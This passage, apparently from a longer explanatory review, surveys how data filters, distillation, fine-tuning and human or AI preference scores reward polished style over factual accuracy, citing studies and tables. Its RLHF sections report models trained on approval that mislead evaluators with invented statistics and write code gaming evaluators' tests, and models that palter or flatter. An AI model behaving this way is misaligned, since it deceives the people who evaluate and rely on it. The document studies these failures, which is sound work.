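In May 2026, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested the FineWeb-Edu classifier in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026). They took 100,000 pages from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen 2.5, rewrite each in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions, using the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from the chip company Nvidia:

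| Classifier | Mean score, original page | Mean score, Wikipedia style | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

The average score rose in each of the 26 subject areas examined. The FineWeb-Edu classifier would have rejected the original but accepted the rewritten version for 6 or 7% of pages (the paper gives both figures). That is a large share, given that the filter kept only about 9% of FineWeb's text.

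Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that the rewriting was imperfect. Qwen may have added or corrected some facts, so part of the rise could reflect better content. They also had three students grade each of 100 pages using the original instructions, and the students gave 0.77 points less on average than a Llama model did. They had picked the pages whose scores rose most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. The comparison still suggests that some of the preference for style comes from Llama's grades and not from the small classifier's attempt to copy them. Someone could exploit this preference to get false claims into training data by rewriting a page.

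Another common type of filter does without grades. Developers collect a small reference set of documents that they consider good and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. They then keep the web pages that look most like the reference set. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a page the score

*s* = *r*/(1 + *r*),

where *r* is the page's frequency in the reference set divided by its frequency on the web. Any feature that is more common in the reference set raises the score, whatever the developers had in mind.

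An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that 60% of the reference documents are short, compared with 20% of web pages, and that 40% of the reference documents are about science, compared with 20% of web pages. Suppose also that length and subject are independent in both collections. For a long page about science, *r* is (0.4/0.8) × (0.4/0.2) = 1, and the score is 0.5. For a short page about something else, *r* is (0.6/0.2) × (0.6/0.8) = 2.25, and the score is 0.69, so the filter ranks the short page higher. Truth affects the score only if true pages are more common in the reference set than on the web and the classifier can recognise them.

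*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that learned to treat short documents as good ones. This happened when the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of questions with model-written answers, whose documents are shorter than typical web pages. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca documents did not remove the preference, which disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the web pages used as bad examples. The problem did not arise with another reference set, KnowledgePile. Many scores for finished answers favour longer ones, but this classifier favoured shorter documents because length happened to separate its good examples from its bad ones.

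### Filtering and benchmark scores

Developers use these filters because models trained on the filtered pages answer more questions correctly. Penedo and colleagues trained small models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to physics, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37%, against 33% for the model trained on FineWeb. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%, and the gain was from 8 to 12 points above chance. The score also rose from 46% to 57% on ARC, which consists of school science questions, and it rose on OpenBookQA, another test of elementary science.

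Nait Saada and colleagues found the same with their reference-set filters. Accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally went up as they kept a smaller share of the web. The exception was a reference set of mathematical pages, where very strict filtering lowered accuracy, perhaps because the remaining pages were too specialised.

These benchmarks have answer keys, so the gains are in factual accuracy, which is evidence against the claim that selecting for style teaches only style. A page that explains a subject clearly, in order and in full sentences is more likely to come from somebody who knows it. Under the joint normal model from the last section, if educational style and accuracy had a correlation of 0.3, the top 9% of pages by style would be about 0.54 standard deviations more accurate than the average page. Such pages also contain more facts per line than an online shop's menu.

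However, the benchmarks cover material similar to what the selection rule favors. The rule used Llama to find material suited to primary and middle school, and ARC and OpenBookQA test science at that level. Penedo and colleagues chose their threshold of 3 as a compromise, because they also wanted good results on tests such as HellaSwag, where a model must pick the sensible continuation of an everyday description. Nait Saada and colleagues found that no single reference set was best on every benchmark, and they recommend treating filters mainly as a way to remove bad pages and bring training data closer to the tests.

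School science is also an easy case under the theory of Kalai and colleagues, because thousands of pages repeat each fact. A multiple-choice score on such material is weak evidence of how well a model knows rare facts or how often it invents figures in its own writing. A filter could raise the score without changing either.

The correlation between tidy explanation and accuracy may also weaken as language models write more of the web's tidy pages.

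### False claims in expert-looking documents

If models learn during pretraining to associate a scholarly style with reliable content, they might end up too trusting of false claims in that style. Several studies have looked at how finished models treat such text, but the results can't prove that pretraining caused the behaviour. Finished models have also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which often teach them to rely on documents that users supply. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train models that differ only in the style of their pretraining pages and then give them the same false documents.

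In the largest study of medical text, Omar and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet Digital Health*) gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts. Some prompts contained real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet. Others contained health myths from social media, or short cases written for the study and checked by doctors. With neutral wording, the models accepted the false claim about 32% of the time overall. The rate was nearly half for discharge notes and about 9% for social media posts.

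The gap is large, but style is only one possible reason. A false line in a discharge note appears among true, consistent details about a patient, and a model has no earlier record of that patient to compare it with. Popular health myths, by contrast, have many rebuttals online that a model will have seen in pretraining.

Omar and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison by varying the wording around the same claims. Models accepted about 35% of claims that came with an appeal to authority, such as a senior doctor's endorsement, which was slightly more than for the neutral version. An appeal to popularity cut acceptance to about 12%. This suggests that models trust a claim much less when it sounds like rumour.

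As an experiment, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In 2024 she uploaded two fake papers about it to a server for unreviewed research. One thanked a colleague at the Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*, and the text stated that the work was made up. *Nature* reported in 2026 that within weeks of the upload, chatbots including Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing bixonimania to users as a real condition. A journal article by other researchers cited one of the fake papers, and the journal later retracted the article.

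Osmanovic Thunström did not publish a comparable invented disease only in casual writing, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the paper format contributed. It does show how hard it is for a system to check claims about a new topic, since almost everything written about bixonimania came from its inventor and no other source contradicted it. A chatbot that described the disease and linked to the papers would have given a false answer grounded in its sources.

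The most systematic comparison of styles suggests that the scholarly one isn't always the most misleading. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write false passages that contradicted facts in Wikidata, a public database, and then rewrite each passage in six styles: Wikipedia entry, science reference, technical language, news report, blog and confident language. They gave the passages to other models along with multiple-choice questions that those models had answered correctly without help.

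A single false passage usually changed the answer. On questions that needed one fact, every model kept its original correct answer less than 20% of the time. Formal styles such as Wikipedia entries and science references misled the models most on these questions. On questions that required a chain of facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director, news reports and confident language were more misleading. Peng and colleagues rescaled the results to make the differences between styles visible, so the effect of style is probably small compared with the effect of having a false passage.

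The models did much better when they were given a true passage and a false one to compare. They tended to favour the true one, and larger models did so more strongly. Peng and colleagues used this to build a detection method in which the model looks up the subject of a suspicious passage in Wikipedia, writes its own account from what it finds, and compares that account with the passage. With this method, the share of false single-fact passages that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters recognised rose from 18% to 71%. On factual errors in multi-step passages, however, the share fell from 72% to 68% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

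## Fine-tuning on another model's answers

A model that has only been pretrained can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may write three more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers change this with *supervised fine-tuning* on example questions and answers. The penalty is the same as in pretraining but usually covers only the answer tokens. People can write the examples, but having a stronger model write them is cheaper. In *distillation*, a weaker "student" model learns from the output of a stronger "teacher".

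As in pretraining, the style recurs in every example, while a particular fact may appear only once. Zhang and Wu (2024) compared how models learn the two in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*. They fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as a million biomedical abstracts. ChatGPT rewrote a sample of the abstracts, sometimes changing only the style and sometimes only the facts, and the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave each version. The preference for academic style grew fast, especially on the first few tokens of a text, where 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts were enough to teach it, while the preference for true statements over false ones grew slowly and accounted for only a small part of the total improvement. When training could adjust only a few hundredths of a percent of the parameters, the model still learned the style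 but far fewer facts.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to guess. Suppose the example answers all give people's birthdays, and the student knows none of them. It gives probability *h* to "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over 365 dates. Its penalty on each date is

−log₂((1 − *h*)/365) ≈ 8.5 − log₂(1 − *h*) bits.

With *h* = 0.5, that is 9.5 bits. Lowering *h* to zero saves one bit on every example, and the student can do this without learning any birthdays. It will then give a date when asked about somebody new, and the date will almost always be wrong. Although the teacher that produced the example answers had learned the birthdays, the student most easily learns from them to answer such questions with a date.

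### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's own. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested these claims by fine-tuning GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of the data came from conversations that users had posted online: about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT responses from a research collection and 10,000 examples from chat servers.

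About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

Tests with answer keys gave a different picture. The researchers used MMLU, a programming test called HumanEval, and Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. Training on the broad mix of conversations didn't improve the models on any of them. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion model, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Meanwhile the models' style moved steadily towards ChatGPT's:

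| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

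The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, so it shows roughly the best an imitator could do. The imitators nearly reached that level on lists and tone.

In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model were asked how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was wrong throughout, beginning with the statement that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the standard version has no critic. Crowd workers who don't know the field can easily miss such errors.

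The drop on Natural Questions may overstate the loss of knowledge. The test counts only exact matches, and Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between the conversational training data and the tests. They also fine-tuned on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, and accuracy rose to 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 27% for the 13-billion-parameter one. So few examples can't have covered much of the test's content, so a good part of the gain probably came from the models learning to present knowledge they already had in the format the test requires.

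Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation is a cheap and useful way to pass on a style, including ChatGPT's tendency to avoid toxic language, but that the gap in ability between the imitating models and ChatGPT came from pretraining. Larger base models did better on every test, while more imitation data did not help.

### What a thousand examples can do

The same month, Meta researchers presented nearly the same idea more optimistically. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, 750 of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and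 most of the rest handwritten. They chose varied questions but kept the answers in a uniform style.

Crowd workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts. They also preferred LIMA to a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The researchers examined 50 of LIMA's answers, judged half excellent, and found that six failed to meet the prompt's requirements.

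These are judgements of overall quality, and the false-promise study shows that such judgements can differ greatly from accuracy. LIMA is good evidence that a model can learn format from few examples, but weaker evidence about knowledge, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether they could teach the model facts. The hypothesis is also hard to test as stated. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its central terms, including "knowledge" and "capabilities", lack precise definitions. Its supporters have cited three quite different findings: that few examples are enough, that changing few parameters is enough, and that a good prompt is enough without any training.

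### Teaching facts that are new to the model

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested facts directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first established which answers Google's PaLM 2-S already knew to short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random ones, making 170 answers per question. A fact counted as "unknown" if none of the 170 was correct, which happened for 36% of the questions. They sorted the known facts into three grades, from those the model always got right to those it got right only occasionally.

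They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped early, at the point of best performance on separate questions, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. If they continued for 50 passes through the data, it learned them all and got worse at other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

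accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*,

where *k* and *u* are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and accuracy is in percent. A fully learned set of known facts gives 44.2%, and a fully learned set of unknown facts gives 28.6%. The measured figure for the latter was lower still, at 25.8%. Even on questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy was down to 55.8%.

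Replacing the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know" largely prevented the damage. With half the examples unknown and early stopping, the ordinary model answered every question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled examples answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over all questions, relabelling reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36% and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%.

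Gekhman and colleagues took their results as partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Most knowledge came from pretraining, but the choice of fine-tuning examples also changed how well the model used that knowledge, which is more than a change of style. Training on facts the model got right only some of the time gave the best results overall. On unseen questions of that kind, the model scored 69.9%, against 60.1% after training only on facts it always got right.

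The experiment covered one model and short answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated it on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, and accuracy on known facts again fell, by about 15 points. It stayed level when they left out the unknown facts. They traced the loss to interference between similar names. Teaching a model that the invented town of "Bergadena" is in Greece made it more likely to misplace real cities such as Milan. With a million invented places, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points when the places had name-like labels and by at most 4 when they had random codes, although the model learned the new "facts" perfectly in both cases.

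If learning to guess were the only cause, the codes should have done as much harm as the names. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, and learning to guess mainly affects questions it could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports earlier findings that fine-tuned models do answer unfamiliar questions in the manner of the unfamiliar examples in their training data. Both effects can occur in the same model.

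Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points by adding a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, which still learned nearly as many new facts. Fine-tuning can therefore teach facts if the data states each one and the training repeats it often enough. Neither condition holds for most facts when the data is a broad sample of ChatGPT conversations.

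### Wrong solutions that still teach

The best evidence that imitating another model can improve more than style comes from reasoning. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write long solutions before answering, in which they try an approach, check it and go back if it fails. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 solutions to mathematics and programming problems written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model a few months earlier, scored 44.6%. The answers were checked against a key, so raters' impressions did not affect the scores.

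The researchers then damaged the training solutions in various ways to see which parts mattered. For this they used about 4,600 solutions by another model, QwQ, and averaged the results over four mathematics tests:

| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct, with all phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
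| Correct, with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Correct, with all digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Correct, with the steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Correct, with steps swapped for ones from other solutions | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the structure of a solution matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because wrong solutions gave about two-thirds of the gain that correct ones did (6.4 points versus 9.6), and entirely corrupt content destroyed the model's ability.

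"Structure" here means more than surface format. The model trained on shuffled steps wrote long answers full of reflective phrases, and over 92% of its answers began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Its answers had the format of careful reasoning, but it scored no better than the original model. Training helped when each step followed from the last, because a model can use that order on a new problem.

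Later work has confirmed the result. *Shape of Thought* (December 2025) found that models can learn more from model-written solutions with wrong answers than from correct solutions written by people.

For a larger comparison in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, then sorted them into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones. Student models trained only on the incorrect solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on the correct ones. On tests of science, programming and general knowledge, the two groups differed by about a point on average.

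A solution with a wrong answer can still be mostly right, since one slip in a long calculation can spoil the result. The student models also didn't memorise the errors. A 4-billion-parameter model answered 13.1% of the training problems correctly before fine-tuning on incorrect solutions and 34.6% afterwards. Yu and colleagues even saw gains on new problems after fine-tuning a student only on problems it could already solve.

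This suggests that the students mostly learned to make better use of abilities they already had. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped about as much as letting the original model try 2 to 16 times and keeping the best answer. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight tries, gained little. The contrast with 2023 is therefore partly due to better base models, as Gudibande and colleagues had predicted.

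### Procedures and particular facts

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated learning facts from learning a skill in one experiment. The facts were tables that assign a random digit to each pair of digits, so a model can only memorise them. The skill was combining several lookups in a branching order, when the student model could previously only work from left to right. They trained the student with on-policy distillation, a method now common for training models such as Gemini and Qwen. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's.

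Averaged over four models, students whose teacher had the skill solved 79.1% of problems with branching patterns they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students whose teacher had extra tables got only 13.1% of single lookups right. They followed the step-by-step format without error but filled in wrong numbers, such as 0135 where the table gives 8135.

The result was the same with real questions. A student trained on the answers of a teacher that knew 84.6% of a set of facts from 2026 scored 9.6% on those facts, slightly below its 11.3% before training. In competition mathematics, training on the answers of a teacher that scored 43.8% raised the student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%.

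Much of the failure with facts came from the formula that the method usually minimises, the "reverse" divergence. This is the sum over tokens of *S* log₂(*S*/*T*), where *S* and *T* are the student's and teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.001, the term for that digit is only about −0.01 bits, which barely penalises the student for giving it so low a probability. The "forward" version, *T* log₂(*T*/*S*), gives the same digit a term of 9.9 bits. With that version, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% for one model and from 33% to 94% for another. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers corresponds to the forward version, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that such fine-tuning can teach facts.

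A student model can thus learn a procedure from examples and apply it to new cases, provided it can already carry out the individual steps. It can learn a fact only if the training data contains it, and learning five tables doesn't help it with a sixth. Imitating the form of a memory search doesn't reliably help either. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that distilled reasoning models were worse at recalling stored facts than models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, and sometimes worse than the base model. Some distilled models wrote "Wait..." as if to reconsider and then kept their first answer.

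Answering medical questions takes both procedures and facts. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on solutions to medical exam questions written by a much stronger DeepSeek model. Accuracy, measured by taking the most common of 64 answers to each question, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. Kimi-K2.6, instructed to ignore tone and fluency, then checked each step of the written reasoning. It found factual errors in 30.6% of the student's steps before fine-tuning and 50.3% after, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's.

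The error rates depend on the judge, but every judge the researchers tried found more errors after distillation, by 8 to 20 percentage points. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their origin found errors in 27.4% of the student's steps before distillation, 40.7% of them after, and 2.4% of the teacher's. The increase was smaller in larger students. But Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker, made fewer errors after distillation, presumably because it had more of the basic task to learn.

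Much of the gain in accuracy came from questions where the correct option had already been the student's second choice, so distillation could improve the answers without adding much medical knowledge. Even on the 784 questions that the student got right both before and after distillation, the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Developers often collect training data by keeping only solutions with correct final answers, and that filter would not catch these errors.

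## Human preferences and AI judges as scores

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers written by others, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer the model writes itself. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, so the score usually comes from people voting between two answers, which most find easier than marking each one out of ten. Public leaderboards rank models with the same kind of vote.

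### Turning votes into numbers

The *Bradley–Terry model*, which carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, converts comparisons into scores. Each competitor *i* has a strength βᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Equal strengths give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards often convert these strengths to the scale of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

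To train a reward model, developers treat each answer as a competitor. The reward model reads a question and an answer and outputs a number *r*. As Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, set out, training lowers the average of

−ln σ(*r*(chosen answer) − *r*(rejected answer))

over all the comparisons. The penalty works as in pretraining: it is small if the reward model gave a high probability to what people actually chose. On a leaderboard the competitors are whole models, and each gets one strength that has to fit all its votes.

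Neither calculation accounts for why people voted as they did, so a vote based on appearance counts as much as one based on knowledge. Suppose 100 people compare the two solder answers, the bare "183 °C" and the tidy one that gives 217 °C. Twenty know the melting point and vote for the true answer, and the other 80 go by appearance and vote for the false one. A reward model that fits these votes exactly scores the false answer ln(80/20) = 1.39 higher. If two chatbots always wrote answers like these and got the same split, a leaderboard would put the less accurate one 400 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 241 points ahead.

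The votes do contain some information about truth. If both answers had the same layout, the 80 uninformed voters would presumably split evenly. The true answer would then get 60 votes out of 100 and lead by ln(60/40) = 0.41. In this example, the difference in layout reverses the result.

A leaderboard at least preserves the size of the majority. Best-of-*n* sampling keeps only the highest-scoring answer, so it would choose the false one every time. The 20 informed votes would only have narrowed the gap between the scores.

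### Long, wrong answers and short, correct ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, measured how raters trade accuracy against other qualities. GPT-4 wrote answers of six kinds to 40 general questions. Some were correct, while others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar, and each kind came in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. The researchers checked and edited the answers by hand. Then 377 crowd workers compared them in pairs, as did 20 people with master's degrees ("experts") and two AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Each of the twelve combinations of kind and length started with a rating of 1000, and these are some of the final ratings:

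| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Bad grammar but no factual errors, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

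The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. One of the long answers recommended reducing stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practicing "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The 55-point gap means the crowd would prefer the answer with major errors about 58% of the time, compared with about 31% for experts.

Wu and Aji conclude that raters penalized factual errors less than brevity or bad grammar. For grammar, this result comes almost entirely from the AI judges. Crowd workers rated answers with major factual errors only 10 points above answers with bad grammar, and experts rated them 216 points below. GPT-4 did detect major errors, but it rated long answers with several minor errors, mostly invented names and wrong numbers, 110 points above short correct answers.

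The expert ratings come from only 200 comparisons, compared with 5,280 for the whole set, so they are less precise. Experts and crowd workers also agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Wu and Aji then asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This clearly improved GPT-4's ratings, especially on accuracy. But scoring accuracy separately doesn't help raters who haven't checked the facts, and it made no significant difference to the crowd workers' ratings.

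### Training on approval

If raters accept some wrong answers, a model trained on their approval could learn to write more wrong answers of the kind they accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human preferences, usually through a reward model.

The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model stories of about 5,000 tokens and had it choose between two answers to a question about each story and argue for its choice. In one version, the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. In another, it was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments. A third experiment used programming problems and rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because the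 researchers had found that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

People then judged answers written before and after the training. The 35 evaluators who judged answers to the story questions had three minutes for each, and ten students of computer science and electronic engineering who judged programs had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Experiment | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
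|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, reward model from ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the experiment with ratings of arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing.

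The trained models argued more consistently for their wrong choices and backed them with more believable invented quotations and statistics. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so the student evaluators depended more on their own tests. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

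*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard example of RLHF going wrong unintentionally. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found two serious problems in the experiments where models answered questions about stories. The reward model was not given the story, so it couldn't identify the right answer. The language model received only about the first 480 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of these shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

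Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used Arena votes, this time with Llama 3.1. They gave both models the full story and let the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it no longer fell.

According to the critique, Wen's team regarded the missing story as part of the design, because a person in a hurry can't check a long text either. That is true of many raters, but the paper doesn't mention the choice and presents the setup as ordinary practice.

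The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original title. A scorer that can't compare an answer with its source rewards persuasive arguments, which a model can learn to supply, but giving the scorer access to the source may raise accuracy, even if it learned from the votes of anonymous visitors. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either, but found that about a third of its problem descriptions were also missing their endings.

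*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF, a model's answers were rated higher but were less honest. The share of answers with the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model made more unverified claims and used more weasel words, empty rhetoric and "paltering" (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

### Reward models that prefer the wrong answer

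Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to test separately how reward models respond to content and to style. For each of about 1,300 prompts, they collected a correct answer and a wrong one. For general-knowledge prompts, GPT-4o wrote both, and people checked that the wrong answer contained the error. In one pair, the only difference is that the wrong answer calls Schrödinger's cat an illustration of quantum "entanglement" instead of "superposition".

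GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with *markdown*, the simple notation that chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. With three styles for the correct answer and three for the wrong one, every prompt gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong answer is short | Wrong answer is long | Wrong answer is long with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer is short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
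| **Correct answer is long** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer is long with markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the easy comparisons, the correct answer also has the style that raters usually like, and in the hard ones the wrong answer has it. A reward model that responded only to content would do equally well on all three groups. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and these four show the range:

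| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork had the best average, but it did slightly worse than guessing on the hard comparisons, and in mathematics it chose the correct answer in only 28.4% of them. SOLAR did better when the correct answer had the plainer style, so a preference for elaborate answers is common but not universal.

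A factual error can have little effect on a reward model's score. One model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48 and an incorrect version containing the word "entanglement" a score of 4.47. When the incorrect version also ended with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66.

Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, much as Wu and Aji recommend for human raters, but this solved only part of the problem. Its correctness score separated good answers from bad ones when they differed in whether they refused a harmful request. In mathematics and programming, the scores of correct and wrong answers largely overlapped.

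These preferences also seem to carry over into training. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models trained with them, and the reward models with better hard accuracy in conversation produced language models that depended less on style. Across tasks in mathematics, programming and safety, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and the trained models' performance was 0.55. With so few models, this correlation could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

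### How a majority becomes a rule

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced such preferences to the votes. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote that version back to the original style, so both versions in each pair were model rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority opinion with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

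On average, the reward models and judges disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. AI judges preferred the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people were evenly split.

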